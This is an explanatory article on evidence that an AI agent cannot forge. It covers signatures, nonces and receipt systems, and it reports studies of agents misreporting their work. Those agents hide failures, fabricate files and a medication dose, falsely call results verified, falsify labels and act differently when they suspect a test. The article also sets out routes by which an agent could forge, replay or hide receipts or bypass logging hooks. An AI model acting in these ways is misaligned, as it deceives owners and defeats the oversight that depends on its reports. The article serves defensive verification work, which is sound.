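# Evidence of completed actions that an AI agent cannot forge

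## What it takes to prove that an action happened

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as send email, make payments, browse websites and run code. People give agents work that they do not watch, then read the agent's report at the end. A model can write that a payment went out whether or not any money moved, and agents do sometimes report steps they never carried out. Evidence of a completed action lets somebody check the report without relying on the agent. It may be a receipt from the payment company, a line on a bank statement, a carrier's delivery scan or a manager's signature. Each kind is produced differently, so an agent would need control of different things to fake it.

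When a customer receives a broken coffee machine, an online shop's agent might have to refund the customer €120, send a replacement and get a manager's approval. These tasks leave traces in different places. The refund changes the ledgers of a payment provider and a bank. Sending the replacement moves a box across the country. The approval is a decision in the manager's head, which others can see only through something the manager does, such as pressing a button.

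### Who is involved

The shop is the owner, meaning that the agent acts for it and it relies on the evidence. The operator runs the computers the agent works on. The shop may be its own operator, or it may rent the agent from another company that has its own interests. If that company earns a fee for every completed refund, it would gain from a false report even if the model never made one.

The runtime is the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls. When the model writes a request to refund €120, for example, the runtime turns it into a message to the payment provider, waits for the reply and returns that reply to the model as text. The model's only evidence that the refund happened is therefore the runtime's copy of the reply.

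The verifier is the person or program that examines the evidence and decides whether the action happened. In the shop, this could be a bookkeeper or a script that compares refunds with the bank account every night. The trust boundary separates what the agent or its operator can alter from what they cannot, and it determines which evidence the verifier can safely use. A log file on the agent's own machine usually lies inside the boundary, while the bank's ledger lies outside it.

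### Claims, records and evidence

The agent's message "I refunded €120" is a claim. A record is something more lasting, such as a log line with a time and an amount. But if the agent can write to the log, that line is no more credible than the message. A record becomes evidence when the verifier has reason to think it would be missing or different if the action had not happened.

Probability theory puts a number on this:

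odds after = odds before × P(record | action happened) ÷ P(record | action did not happen)

Suppose that 95 of every 100 refunds go through (the figures here are invented), so the odds that any one refund went through start at 19 to 1. An agent that always writes "refund sent" produces that message whether or not the refund went through. The chance of seeing the message after a real refund, divided by the chance of seeing it after a failed one, is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 19 to 1. If the shop instead checks the payment provider's ledger, where an entry appears for 99% of real refunds and one in a thousand failed ones, the fraction is 990 and the odds rise to about 18,800 to 1. A forger tries to raise the bottom of that fraction, which is the chance that the record appears when the action didn't happen.

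A record's plausibility is weak evidence that the action happened. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, print two tables of accuracy scores for text classifiers and ask which one came from a real experiment, when neither did. Their subject is scientific fraud, but the same point applies to a refund log. A reader who has only the figures can judge whether they are believable, and a language model is good at producing believable figures.

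### From the event to the verifier

Evidence reaches the verifier in steps. For the refund, the event is the movement of €120 from the shop's account to the customer's card. Something has to observe that event. The provider's ledger software observes it directly, while the runtime observes only the provider's reply. The observer produces a statement ("120 EUR refunded, order 5518, 14:02"), which is signed with a key and stored. Later, the verifier fetches the signed statement and checks it.

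Each step can fail. The money may go to the wrong card. Someone may send the runtime a fake reply. The observer may write "refunded" when the refund is still waiting in a queue. Someone may have stolen the signing key. The receipt for a second, unauthorised refund may disappear from storage. The verifier may open a page that the agent built to show the refund as confirmed.

A forger needs only one of these openings and will take the easiest, so a forgery is roughly as hard as defeating the weakest step, and strengthening any other step adds nothing. Keita and Homan acknowledge this in the threat model for K-Veritas, their tool for signing records of experiments. The tool catches an author who edits the numbers or the logs after the run. But a compromised operating system can feed it false readings, which it will then sign, and anyone who steals the signing key can produce valid attestations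 for anything. Keita and Homan argue that the tool still makes fabrication harder, because a fabricator who would otherwise need only a text editor has to run real computation or compromise the core of an operating system.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 64 hexadecimal characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. A shop can store the hash of a receipt, then recompute it from the receipt a year later and compare the two to learn whether anyone has altered the receipt. The shop must store the hash where an agent can't change it, because anyone can compute a hash, and an agent that rewrites the receipt could replace the stored hash with one that matches.

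A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key shared by the payment provider and the shop. The provider runs the key and the message "refund 120 EUR, order 5518" through a function that produces a short tag, and the shop repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. Without the key, nobody can work out the right tag for "refund 1200 EUR". But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If the key is in a settings file that the agent can read, the agent can forge confirmations. Even if the agent cannot read the key, the tag would not convince an outside auditor, because the shop could have made it.

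A digital signature uses two keys. The signer makes the tag with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A small example shows how this works in RSA, the oldest of the widely used schemes. The provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 private. If the hash of the receipt is 5, the provider raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check it, the shop raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, which matches the hash. If somebody changes the amount and the hash becomes 6, the signature no longer matches. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private 7 and sign, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

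A valid signature shows which key made it, but not who owns that key. An agent could generate its own key pair, label the public key "payment provider" and sign a fake receipt that passes verification. A certificate guards against this. It is a statement, signed by an authority the verifier already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. In the toy example, it would link the key (33, 3) to the payment provider. The authority's key may need its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the verifier has held from the start.

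An agent could also present a genuine receipt for a different action. If the same customer had a €120 refund in March, the agent could submit that receipt in December, and all its signatures would be valid. A nonce, a fresh random number that ties evidence to one request, prevents this. The shop picks a number, for example 83190427, and sends it with the refund request, and the provider includes it in the signed receipt. The March receipt doesn't contain that number. The shop has to choose the nonce, or at least remember it, because an agent that could choose any nonce could reuse the one from March.

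### What "unforgeable" means

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest introduced cryptography's standard definition of an unforgeable signature in the 1980s. It describes a game in which an attacker receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed. A scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible probability of winning.

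The toy scheme fails this test. Suppose the attacker asks for signatures on 3 and 5 and receives 9 and 14. Multiplying 9 by 14 and taking the remainder after division by 33 gives 27, which is a valid signature on 15, so the attacker has forged a signature without learning the private number. Real schemes hash and pad the message before signing it, so multiplying two signatures no longer produces a valid signature on another message.

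Keita and Homan build their own guarantee on this one. Let R be the record of what their tool observed, and let R* and σ* be a record and a signature that an attacker puts forward. They require that

Pr[ Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero for the methods they use, RSA signatures and SHA-256. The bound holds for attackers "in the covered class", and the thief with the signing key and the owner of a doctored operating system fall outside it.

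The definition of unforgeability has the same gaps. It assumes that the private key stays private, but keys get stolen. It also doesn't require signed statements to be true. In the security game that defines unforgeability, the attacker may request signatures freely, and none of those signatures count as forgeries. An agent that can ask a signing service to sign "refund sent" is in the same position, so it can obtain a valid signature on a false statement without committing forgery under the definition.

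Keeping the private key away from the agent therefore does not by itself prove that a recorded action happened. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for communication among agents in which a lower layer of software, the kernel, holds the agent's private key and does all the signing, so the agent's own code has no access to the key. It concludes that a valid entry shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless somebody has compromised the kernel. That follows only if the kernel writes the entry from what it observed. If the kernel signs whatever text the agent passes down, the agent can still get a false entry signed.

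A human's signature leaves a different gap because it doesn't prove that the person understood and intended the specific effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls proving this an open problem, but considers proof that the holder of a key produced a signature reliably achievable. The model's own reasoning connects the manager's "yes, sort it out" to the command that moves €120, and that reasoning leaves no cryptographic trace. The paper argues that more cryptography will not close the gap. Either a person has to approve the consequential step itself, or somebody has to show by formal methods that the step falls within the original instruction.

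### Whether the mathematics still holds

Signatures also rest on the belief that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Part of that belief weakened on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used across the internet while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and are not software bugs. The companies had told the US government about them. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of in several years.

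The replacements are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noticed that this assurance seemed to cover only research that Anthropic had already published. Two days later, the companies stated that the unpublished findings do not affect those standards either, which settles the matter if their word is accepted.

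We can only infer which older schemes the findings affect. In a joint statement on 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA referred only to "some cryptography currently in use" and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In an advisory published the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to look out for particular algorithms, including most elliptic curves, a family of schemes with shorter keys than RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, both common in signatures. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken,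 and added that cryptographers call a scheme broken once it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a working system.

Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified RSA and the larger curve P-384, so the advisory would recommend them with or without a new attack. This is a fair objection to inferring the attack's target from the list of recommended algorithms, but it doesn't explain the urgency. The companies have also since confirmed that the government's announcement referred to their discoveries. So there is a real finding, and it most likely affects 256-bit curves, but nobody who knows has said so publicly. RSA seems to be unaffected. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes its continued acceptance as a hint that AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers.

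The published results are easier to judge, and two of them concern signatures. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. Outsiders could check the attack without trusting Anthropic, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can take the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choosing. (The chosen message does the work of a nonce here. Nobody could have prepared the answer beforehand.)

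In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against module lattices, the mathematical structures beneath ML-DSA, which is NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. This result does affect a standard that people are adopting, but only in theory. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The group worried that enlarging the keys would add less security against quantum computers than people had assumed, and that the attack will probably improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise found that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Neither of these published results lets anyone forge a signature under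 a scheme in wide use.

A customer may dispute a refund years after the receipt was signed, and once a signature scheme is broken, a forger can backdate receipts. Some agent designs are more exposed than others. HDP, a scheme for recording delegated authority that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes, relies on Ed25519, whereas K-Veritas signs with 4,096-bit RSA. Moving to a better scheme does not help until the verifier stops accepting the old one because, as Valsorda points out, authentication is secure only when the system trusts no vulnerable keys. The examples on the NSA's list are all public-key schemes, not hash functions or MACs.

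### Agent non-repudiation

A signature covers one statement, but the shop may need to show how the refund, the replacement and the approval fit together as parts of one job. Security engineers have long used "non-repudiation" to mean that a party cannot later deny having sent or received a message. Keita and Homan extend the term to agents and define it formally.

Someone first fixes a designation D, a rule that picks out the actions that must be accounted for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the launching of sub-agents. A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to D if, for every executed action x_k that D picks out, the record contains an entry e_k that binds together

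- the identity α_k of the agent that performed the action,
- its content (ι_k, ω_k), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and
- its position in the order of the session.

If any party, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these after the session, a verifier must reject the record and locate the altered entry.

In the shop, if the evidence didn't cover the content of an action, €120 could be changed to €1,200 afterwards. If it didn't cover who acted, the main agent could blame a sub-agent. If it didn't cover the order of events, an agent could send the money, get the manager's approval an hour later and claim that the approval came first.

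The records must be complete as well as bound, meaning that they leave nothing out. Keita and Homan hold that the system must be built to guarantee this, so that no designated action can take effect before its entry is in the record. Telling the agent to keep a log is not enough, since a bug or a dishonest operator could let an action happen without an entry. K-Veritas places a hook where the agent calls its tools, and the hook commits each entry before the action goes ahead. Every entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. An outside service signs the start and the end of the chain, and it sees only hashes.

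The content guarantee covers only what the system logged at the time. If the payment provider replied "accepted" and the customer's bank rejected the refund the next day, the entry is still genuine, unaltered and in the right place, even though the customer has not received the money. The outside service cannot catch the error because it cannot check a hash against a bank account. The completeness guarantee is also limited, because it covers only actions that pass through the hook. An agent that finds another way to the payment system, such as a browser window where the manager is still logged in, can act without being recorded.

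### Four questions to ask of any evidence

The weak points along the path from event to verifier suggest four questions. If the operator is not the owner, "the agent" in these questions should include the operator.

1. Could the signer observe the effect?
2. Does the agent control the signer, or what the signer sees?
3. Does something in the evidence tie it to this request?
4. Does the evidence reach the verifier by a path that the agent cannot alter?

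Observation comes first because no later step can add information that the signer lacked. For a €120 refund, the runtime's signature can show that the runtime sent the request and received a reply, and the payment provider's signature can show that the provider debited the shop. Only the customer's bank can confirm that the money arrived, so a verifier who needs to know that can't rely on the runtime's signature.

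An agent without access to a carrier's signing key may still control the evidence indirectly, by deciding what the carrier sees. If the agent arranges for an empty box to go out with a proper label, the carrier will scan the parcel and sign an honest statement about its journey, even though the customer receives no coffee machine.

A receipt needs to identify the request in more detail than people tend to include. An order number rules out receipts from other orders, but the nonce is needed to rule out an earlier receipt for the same order. The signed text must also include the amount and the recipient, or the agent can present a genuine receipt for €12 as one for €120.

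The path a receipt takes matters even when its signature is sound. Suppose the payment provider emails a confirmation of each refund to a mailbox that the agent manages. Unless the emails carry a signature that the bookkeeper checks, the agent can forge a confirmation. With such a signature, the agent can no longer alter the emails, but it can still delete them. Deletion does little harm if the bookkeeper expects exactly one receipt for each refund and treats a missing one as a failure. But if the agent makes a second refund that nobody asked for, it can hide that refund by deleting the receipt, because nobody is expecting one. To catch this, the bookkeeper would have to get the list of refunds directly from the provider.

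The manager's approval is the hardest of the three tasks to assess with these questions. Only the manager can witness the decision, so the manager is clearly the right signer. But the manager usually sees a summary on a screen, and in many set-ups the agent wrote that summary. A manager who reads "refund €120 for order 5518" and presses the button has approved those words, but the signature is no evidence that the agent then sent €120 to that customer.

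## Agents' own reports and the receipts issued by their software

How much a shop can trust an agent's message "I refunded €120" depends on what the agent writes when a refund fails. If the agent always reported failures, the shop could rely on the message almost as much as on the payment provider's ledger. Researchers can measure how often agents report failures by giving them tasks that cannot succeed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models this way.

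### What agents report when a task fails

Guo and colleagues prepared 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task required the agent to read, find or download a file, and the researchers broke something the agent needed for it. They kept the user's instructions ordinary, removing any wording that pressed the agent to make things up or warned it not to.

They define deception by comparing the agent's final report R with the full record τ of what it did. For a goal g, the function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and deception occurs when

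Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

The definition covers cases where the report reads as a success but the record shows a failure. It doesn't require intent, so it includes an agent that overlooks an error message as well as one that hides it. GPT-5 read each final answer and judged whether it disclosed the problem. Under the generous rules, an agent that invented a file counted as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was made up.

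| What the researchers broke | What they counted | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for opening files | Failure not reported | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file, which lacked the answer | Failure not reported | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi-k2) |
| Access to the requested file, with a similarly named one beside it | Answer silently taken from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
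| The download tool, which was missing | Failure not reported | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| | File fabricated | 22.3% | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5) | 42.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The document to download, which did not exist | Failure not reported | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| | File fabricated | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5) | 70.0% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

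In one run, an agent searched for a patient's dose of the blood thinner Xarelto and found nothing, then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In other runs, agents wrote an entire medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. A fabricated file does more damage than a false sentence because it looks like evidence to an owner who distrusts the agent's report and opens the folder to check.

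GPT-5 is the exception in the last two rows. When the document did not exist, it reported the failure every time. It still wrote substitute files, but labelled them as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception is the likely cause. GPT-5 was also the judge and may have been lenient with its own answers. That leniency should have helped it in every test, but it left 72.5% of failures unreported when the download tool was missing. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so each seems to be based on only 40 tasks, and small differences between models mean little.

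Since every task in the set fails, these rates estimate the denominator in the odds formula, the chance of seeing a success message when the task failed. If an agent reports all its successes and conceals 62.5% of its failures, its success message multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.625, or 1.6. With the invented figures for the shop's refunds, this raises the odds from 19 to 1 to about 30 to 1, whereas the payment provider's ledger raised them to about 18,800 to 1. An agent that concealed a tenth as many failures would raise them to about 300 to 1.

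Guo and colleagues then took three models with high rates and told them not to guess or simulate and to report anything abnormal. On the file-reading tasks, the rate fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. The instruction is worth adding, but the best of these agents still hid a quarter of its failures.

Agents left more failures unreported when they had to answer in a strict format, such as choosing one of several options. When the researchers dropped such requirements, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and by less for the other two models. Businesses often require strict formats so that other software can read the answer. A format with an explicit option for failure might avoid the problem, but the researchers did not test one. Agents also reported more failures when they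 only had to download a file, with no follow-up task, but two of the three models then fabricated files slightly more often.

### How the rates have moved in 2026

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers now publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and most of these measurements show false reports becoming rarer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which the company's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 each wrote the final turn of real ChatGPT conversations. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI compared many behaviours at once without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this is moderate evidence of a real drop. In coding work inside the company, however, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5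 did, and OpenAI saw it fabricate research results. In one case it edited a research draft to describe an equation as computed and verified when it was neither. When the user challenged it, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer.

The next model, Astra, did much better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Sol's final reports on coding tasks were misleading four times as often as Astra's. The misleading reports included false statements about completed actions and checks. In another test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, much like the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tests. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so false reports are probably rarer in ordinary use.

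OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both models. A monitoring model raised low-severity flags on 13.6% of the tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Overclaiming success is a typical reason for these flags, but they also cover other kinds of misbehaviour, so Astra's rate of false reports alone must be lower than 13.6%. Nothing here suggests that it is negligible.

Anthropic's models seem to be improving in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card for the preceding model, Fable 5, gives Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview,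 says that earlier models often invented tool calls and results as though a shell or database had really run, whereas Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool.

However, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. If its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, called for a false statement, it complied more often when it judged the harm to be low. The operator usually writes the system prompt, so an operator paid per completed refund could affect how honestly the agent reports refunds, even if the model rarely makes false reports on its own.

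Low rates in tests may also be partly due to models noticing that they are being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The fall in false reports is too large and appears in too many different tests to dismiss, but its size in unwatched work remains uncertain.

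### How a runtime issues a receipt

Even if few reports are false, the shop still doesn't know which ones. The runtime can often determine whether a report about a tool call is true, because it makes the calls itself and has a copy of every reply. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system that turns those copies into receipts.

Suppose a shop employee asks the agent whether Alice, a customer, has written about her order. The model requests an email search. The runtime performs the search, writes a receipt and tags it using a secret key kept from the model. It then gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, but not the full receipt. The model writes its answer and cites the identifier as evidence. A checking program compares the answer with the stored receipt, and the employee sees the answer with a trust rating.

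The receipt has these fields besides the tag:

| Field | Contents | In the printed signature formula? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier for the receipt | Yes |
| tool_name | The tool, here email search | Yes |
| input_hash | SHA-256 hash of the search parameters | Yes |
| output_hash | SHA-256 hash of the raw results | Yes |
| result_count | The number of results, for example 3 | No |
| facts | Details from the results, such as sender and subject | No |
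| timestamp_ms | The time of the call | Yes |
| duration_ms | How long the call took | No |

Basu prints the formula for the tag as

signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key)

The formula leaves out the count and the facts, the two fields that the checking program relies on most. But Basu's text lists the count among the fields that nobody can change without invalidating the signature, so either the formula is incomplete or the signature does not protect the count. The hash of the raw results would still expose a changed count if the runtime keeps those results and somebody recomputes the count from them, but adding the missing fields to the formula would be simpler.

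The tag is an HMAC, a message authentication code, though Basu calls it a signature. It stops the model from forging a receipt, but a shop that rents its agent from another company can't rely on it as proof, because that company holds the key and could forge receipts itself.

The runtime issues exactly one receipt per call, so the checking program can also look for receipts for calls that the model's answer leaves out. If the agent refunded two customers and mentioned only one, the receipt for the other refund would still be in the session's ledger. As with K-Veritas and its hook, this works only for calls that pass through the runtime. When an outside agent makes its own calls, NabaOS has no receipts and has to check results independently, for example by fetching each web page the agent cites.

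### Comparing claims with receipts

A receipt for an email search doesn't support everything that an agent might write about Alice's emails. NabaOS therefore asks the model to label each factual claim by where it came from. Basu takes the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source, and gives each a different check:

- For direct tool output, such as "Alice sent three emails", the program finds the receipt, checks the tag and compares the count and details.
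- For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the facts behind the inference are in a receipt.
- For a comparison, it checks that the comparison is valid.
- For information from an outside source, it checks that the agent really fetched that source.
- For a claim of absence, such as "there are no emails from Alice", it checks that the search returned zero results.
- A claim with no evidence gets a flag, since there is nothing to check it against.

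The labels replace a yes or no that would mislead the reader. Nobody can verify from a mailbox that Alice is worried, but that may be a fair interpretation of what she wrote, and the label shows the employee that it is an interpretation.

The weakness is that the model does the labelling. Claude followed the labelling instruction about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. NabaOS treats an unlabelled answer as having no evidence, but a dishonest model could label every inference as direct output, as Basu acknowledges. The program can still catch a reference to a receipt that doesn't exist, a count that differs from the recorded one, or a claim of "no results" when the search returned some, because these checks don't depend on the labels.

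### The test on 1,800 scenarios

To test NabaOS, Basu built a benchmark of 1,800 agent answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. 600 were accurate, and Basu made the other 1,200 by inserting an error into a correct answer, with 200 errors of each of six types. For example, Basu faked a tool call by adding a reference to a call that never took place, and created a wrong count by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails".

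Basu compared NabaOS with four ways of checking the text of an answer. Self-consistency asks the model the same question twice and flags differences. Grounding checks whether each claim is similar in meaning to the tool's output. Pattern matching looks for signs of error such as mismatched numbers. A small trained classifier predicts errors from statistical features of the answer. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the accurate answers, adding about 12 milliseconds per answer. The classifier came second, catching 68% with 10% false alarms. Grounding caught 52% and raised the most false alarms, 18%, because it often flagged correct paraphrases as mismatches.

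| Type of error | NabaOS | Classifier | Self-consistency | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% | 38% | 20% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% | 45% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% | 30% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% | 55% | 15% |
| False claim of no results | 91.3% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% | 48% | 12% |

The overall rate of 91% for NabaOS doesn't match its rates for the individual error types. Each type makes up a sixth of the errors, so the overall rate should be the average of the column, which is 87%. The ranking of the methods is the same with either figure. It is also odd that 5.8% of invented tool calls got through, since checking for a missing receipt should never fail. Perhaps the program did not always recognise that a sentence referred to a tool call.

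The benchmark's synthetic design is a more serious problem. Basu inserted the errors by rule, and several of the rules mirror the checks that NabaOS performs. For example, an invented call refers to a missing receipt, which NabaOS checks for. Real agents may distort a result in ways that no field records, such as a misleading paraphrase whose individual words are all accurate. Basu lists both problems as limitations.

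Two-thirds of the benchmark's answers contain errors, far more than a shop should expect. If 50 of 1,000 reports were false, NabaOS would flag about 46 of them at its published rates, along with about 38 of the 950 accurate ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be mistaken. That may be tolerable for refunds, where a bookkeeper can look up each flagged case. NabaOS is less often wrong when it approves a claim. Claims it rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data.

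### Proofs that the model ran correctly

Cryptographers have developed another kind of evidence about AI systems, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a language model, the proof would show that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt. It could do this without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which the developer may not want to publish.

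Such a proof would help a shop that pays for an expensive model and suspects the operator of running a cheap one. It could also show whether the operator had altered the model's text. But it would not show that the refund took place. A model can write "I refunded €120" without making the refund and without any error in its computation, and the proof would confirm only that the model wrote the sentence. Basu makes this point about invented answers in general, and faster proofs would not change it.

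They are also slow at present. Basu cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that is thousands of times slower than running the model, and zkAgent, a 2026 system for agents that needs minutes per query. Lighter methods guarantee less. TOPLOC, for example, detects a substituted model from intermediate values in its computation, but it doesn't address whether the output is correct.

Basu suggests combining the two kinds of evidence, so that a proof covers the model and receipts cover its claims. Together they would cover more of the path from the event to the verifier, but they would still depend on the runtime to supply the payment provider's reply as text in the prompt. If that text is false, the model's report can be wrong even if the model runs correctly and reports the text accurately.

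### Binding a claim to its source

In October, *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed a problem that separate receipts do not solve. An agent's answer can cite a genuine document and come with a genuine log, even though the cited passage belongs to another run or an older version of the document. For example, the shop's agent might write that the supplier's warranty covers the coffee machine's pump, and support this with an accurate quotation from last year's warranty.

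Their system, EC-Agent, records exactly where each claim appears in the agent's output, which passage supports it, which version of the document the agent saw, and everything the agent did up to its answer. It then hashes these together:

D = SHA-256(domain label ‖ D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ ρ_c ‖ H_R ‖ H_m)

The symbol ‖ means joining data end to end, and the domain label is fixed text that keeps these hashes distinct from others. D_exec is the hash of the ordered actions, h_c is the hash of the claim, and ρ_c is the claim's position in the output. H_R is the hash of the references to supporting passages, and H_m identifies the run and its documents. If someone swaps in a passage from another version, H_R or H_m changes and D no longer matches.

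EC-Agent detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. It also caught 99% of claims moved from one answer to another, while a citation and a separate log caught 18%, or 23% when both had the same run number. Storing more records therefore helps little here unless something links them.

A correctly bound passage may still fail to support the claim. EC-Agent's simplest test of support accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the passage. By that test, the passage "the refund for order 5518 was rejected" supports the claim "the refund for order 5518 was sent", since only one word differs. Hu and colleagues altered 16 claims so that enough words still matched, and the system accepted all 16. They had expected this, and used it to show that a record can be intact without supporting the claim.

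A stricter test also looks for opposites and for conflicting numbers, names and dates. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled, it wrongly accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the word-matching test. It wrongly accepted 9% on types of error that were not used to develop it. It also found support for fewer of the claims that needed it, 45% compared with 58% for the word-matching test.

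EC-Agent's receipts contain hashes but no signature, so the design assumes that the program running the agent and the program recording its actions are both honest. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and leave signed records or special hardware to others. They built the system mainly to check statements drawn from documents. To check a claim that a refund was made, EC-Agent would have to use the payment provider's reply as the document, and it cannot verify that the reply is authentic.

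### Moving the key out of the agent's reach

A month later, *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) focused on protecting the signing key. If the receipt software runs in the same process as the agent, the two share memory, and malicious code that gets into the agent might read the key. Epistemic Guard therefore puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It relays every request and reply, signs a receipt for each call, and removes the signing key from the settings it gives the tools.

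The receipts distinguish between calls that succeed, run and return an error, are refused before they start, or break off when the tool crashes. Only a receipt for a successful call can support a statement that something was done, but an agent may describe a refused call as completed. After a crash, the receipt records as a precaution that the call ran and did not succeed, although the actual outcome is unknown. The payment provider might have sent the €120 just before the connection broke, so a shop that read the receipt as proof of failure and tried again could pay the customer twice.

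Before the user sees a reply, a small classifier looks for sentences that claim a completed action. The software then searches for a successful, correctly signed receipt of the right kind and compares details such as file names and email addresses. If nothing matches, it sends the reply back to the model for another attempt. Unlike NabaOS, this software doesn't need the model to label its claims, so the model can't escape the check by mislabelling them.

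Maxwell reports 93.2% accuracy on 250 stored replies, compared with 86.8% and 86.4% for two larger language models acting as judges. But 100 of those replies came from chats with no tools. The software scored 91% on these with or without its receipt check, so they test the classifier and not the receipts. A further 60 replies came from agents using real tools, some of which Maxwell made fail on purpose. The software caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims in this set but wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies, for an accuracy of 76.7%. One of the judge models got 80%, a difference that could easily be chance.

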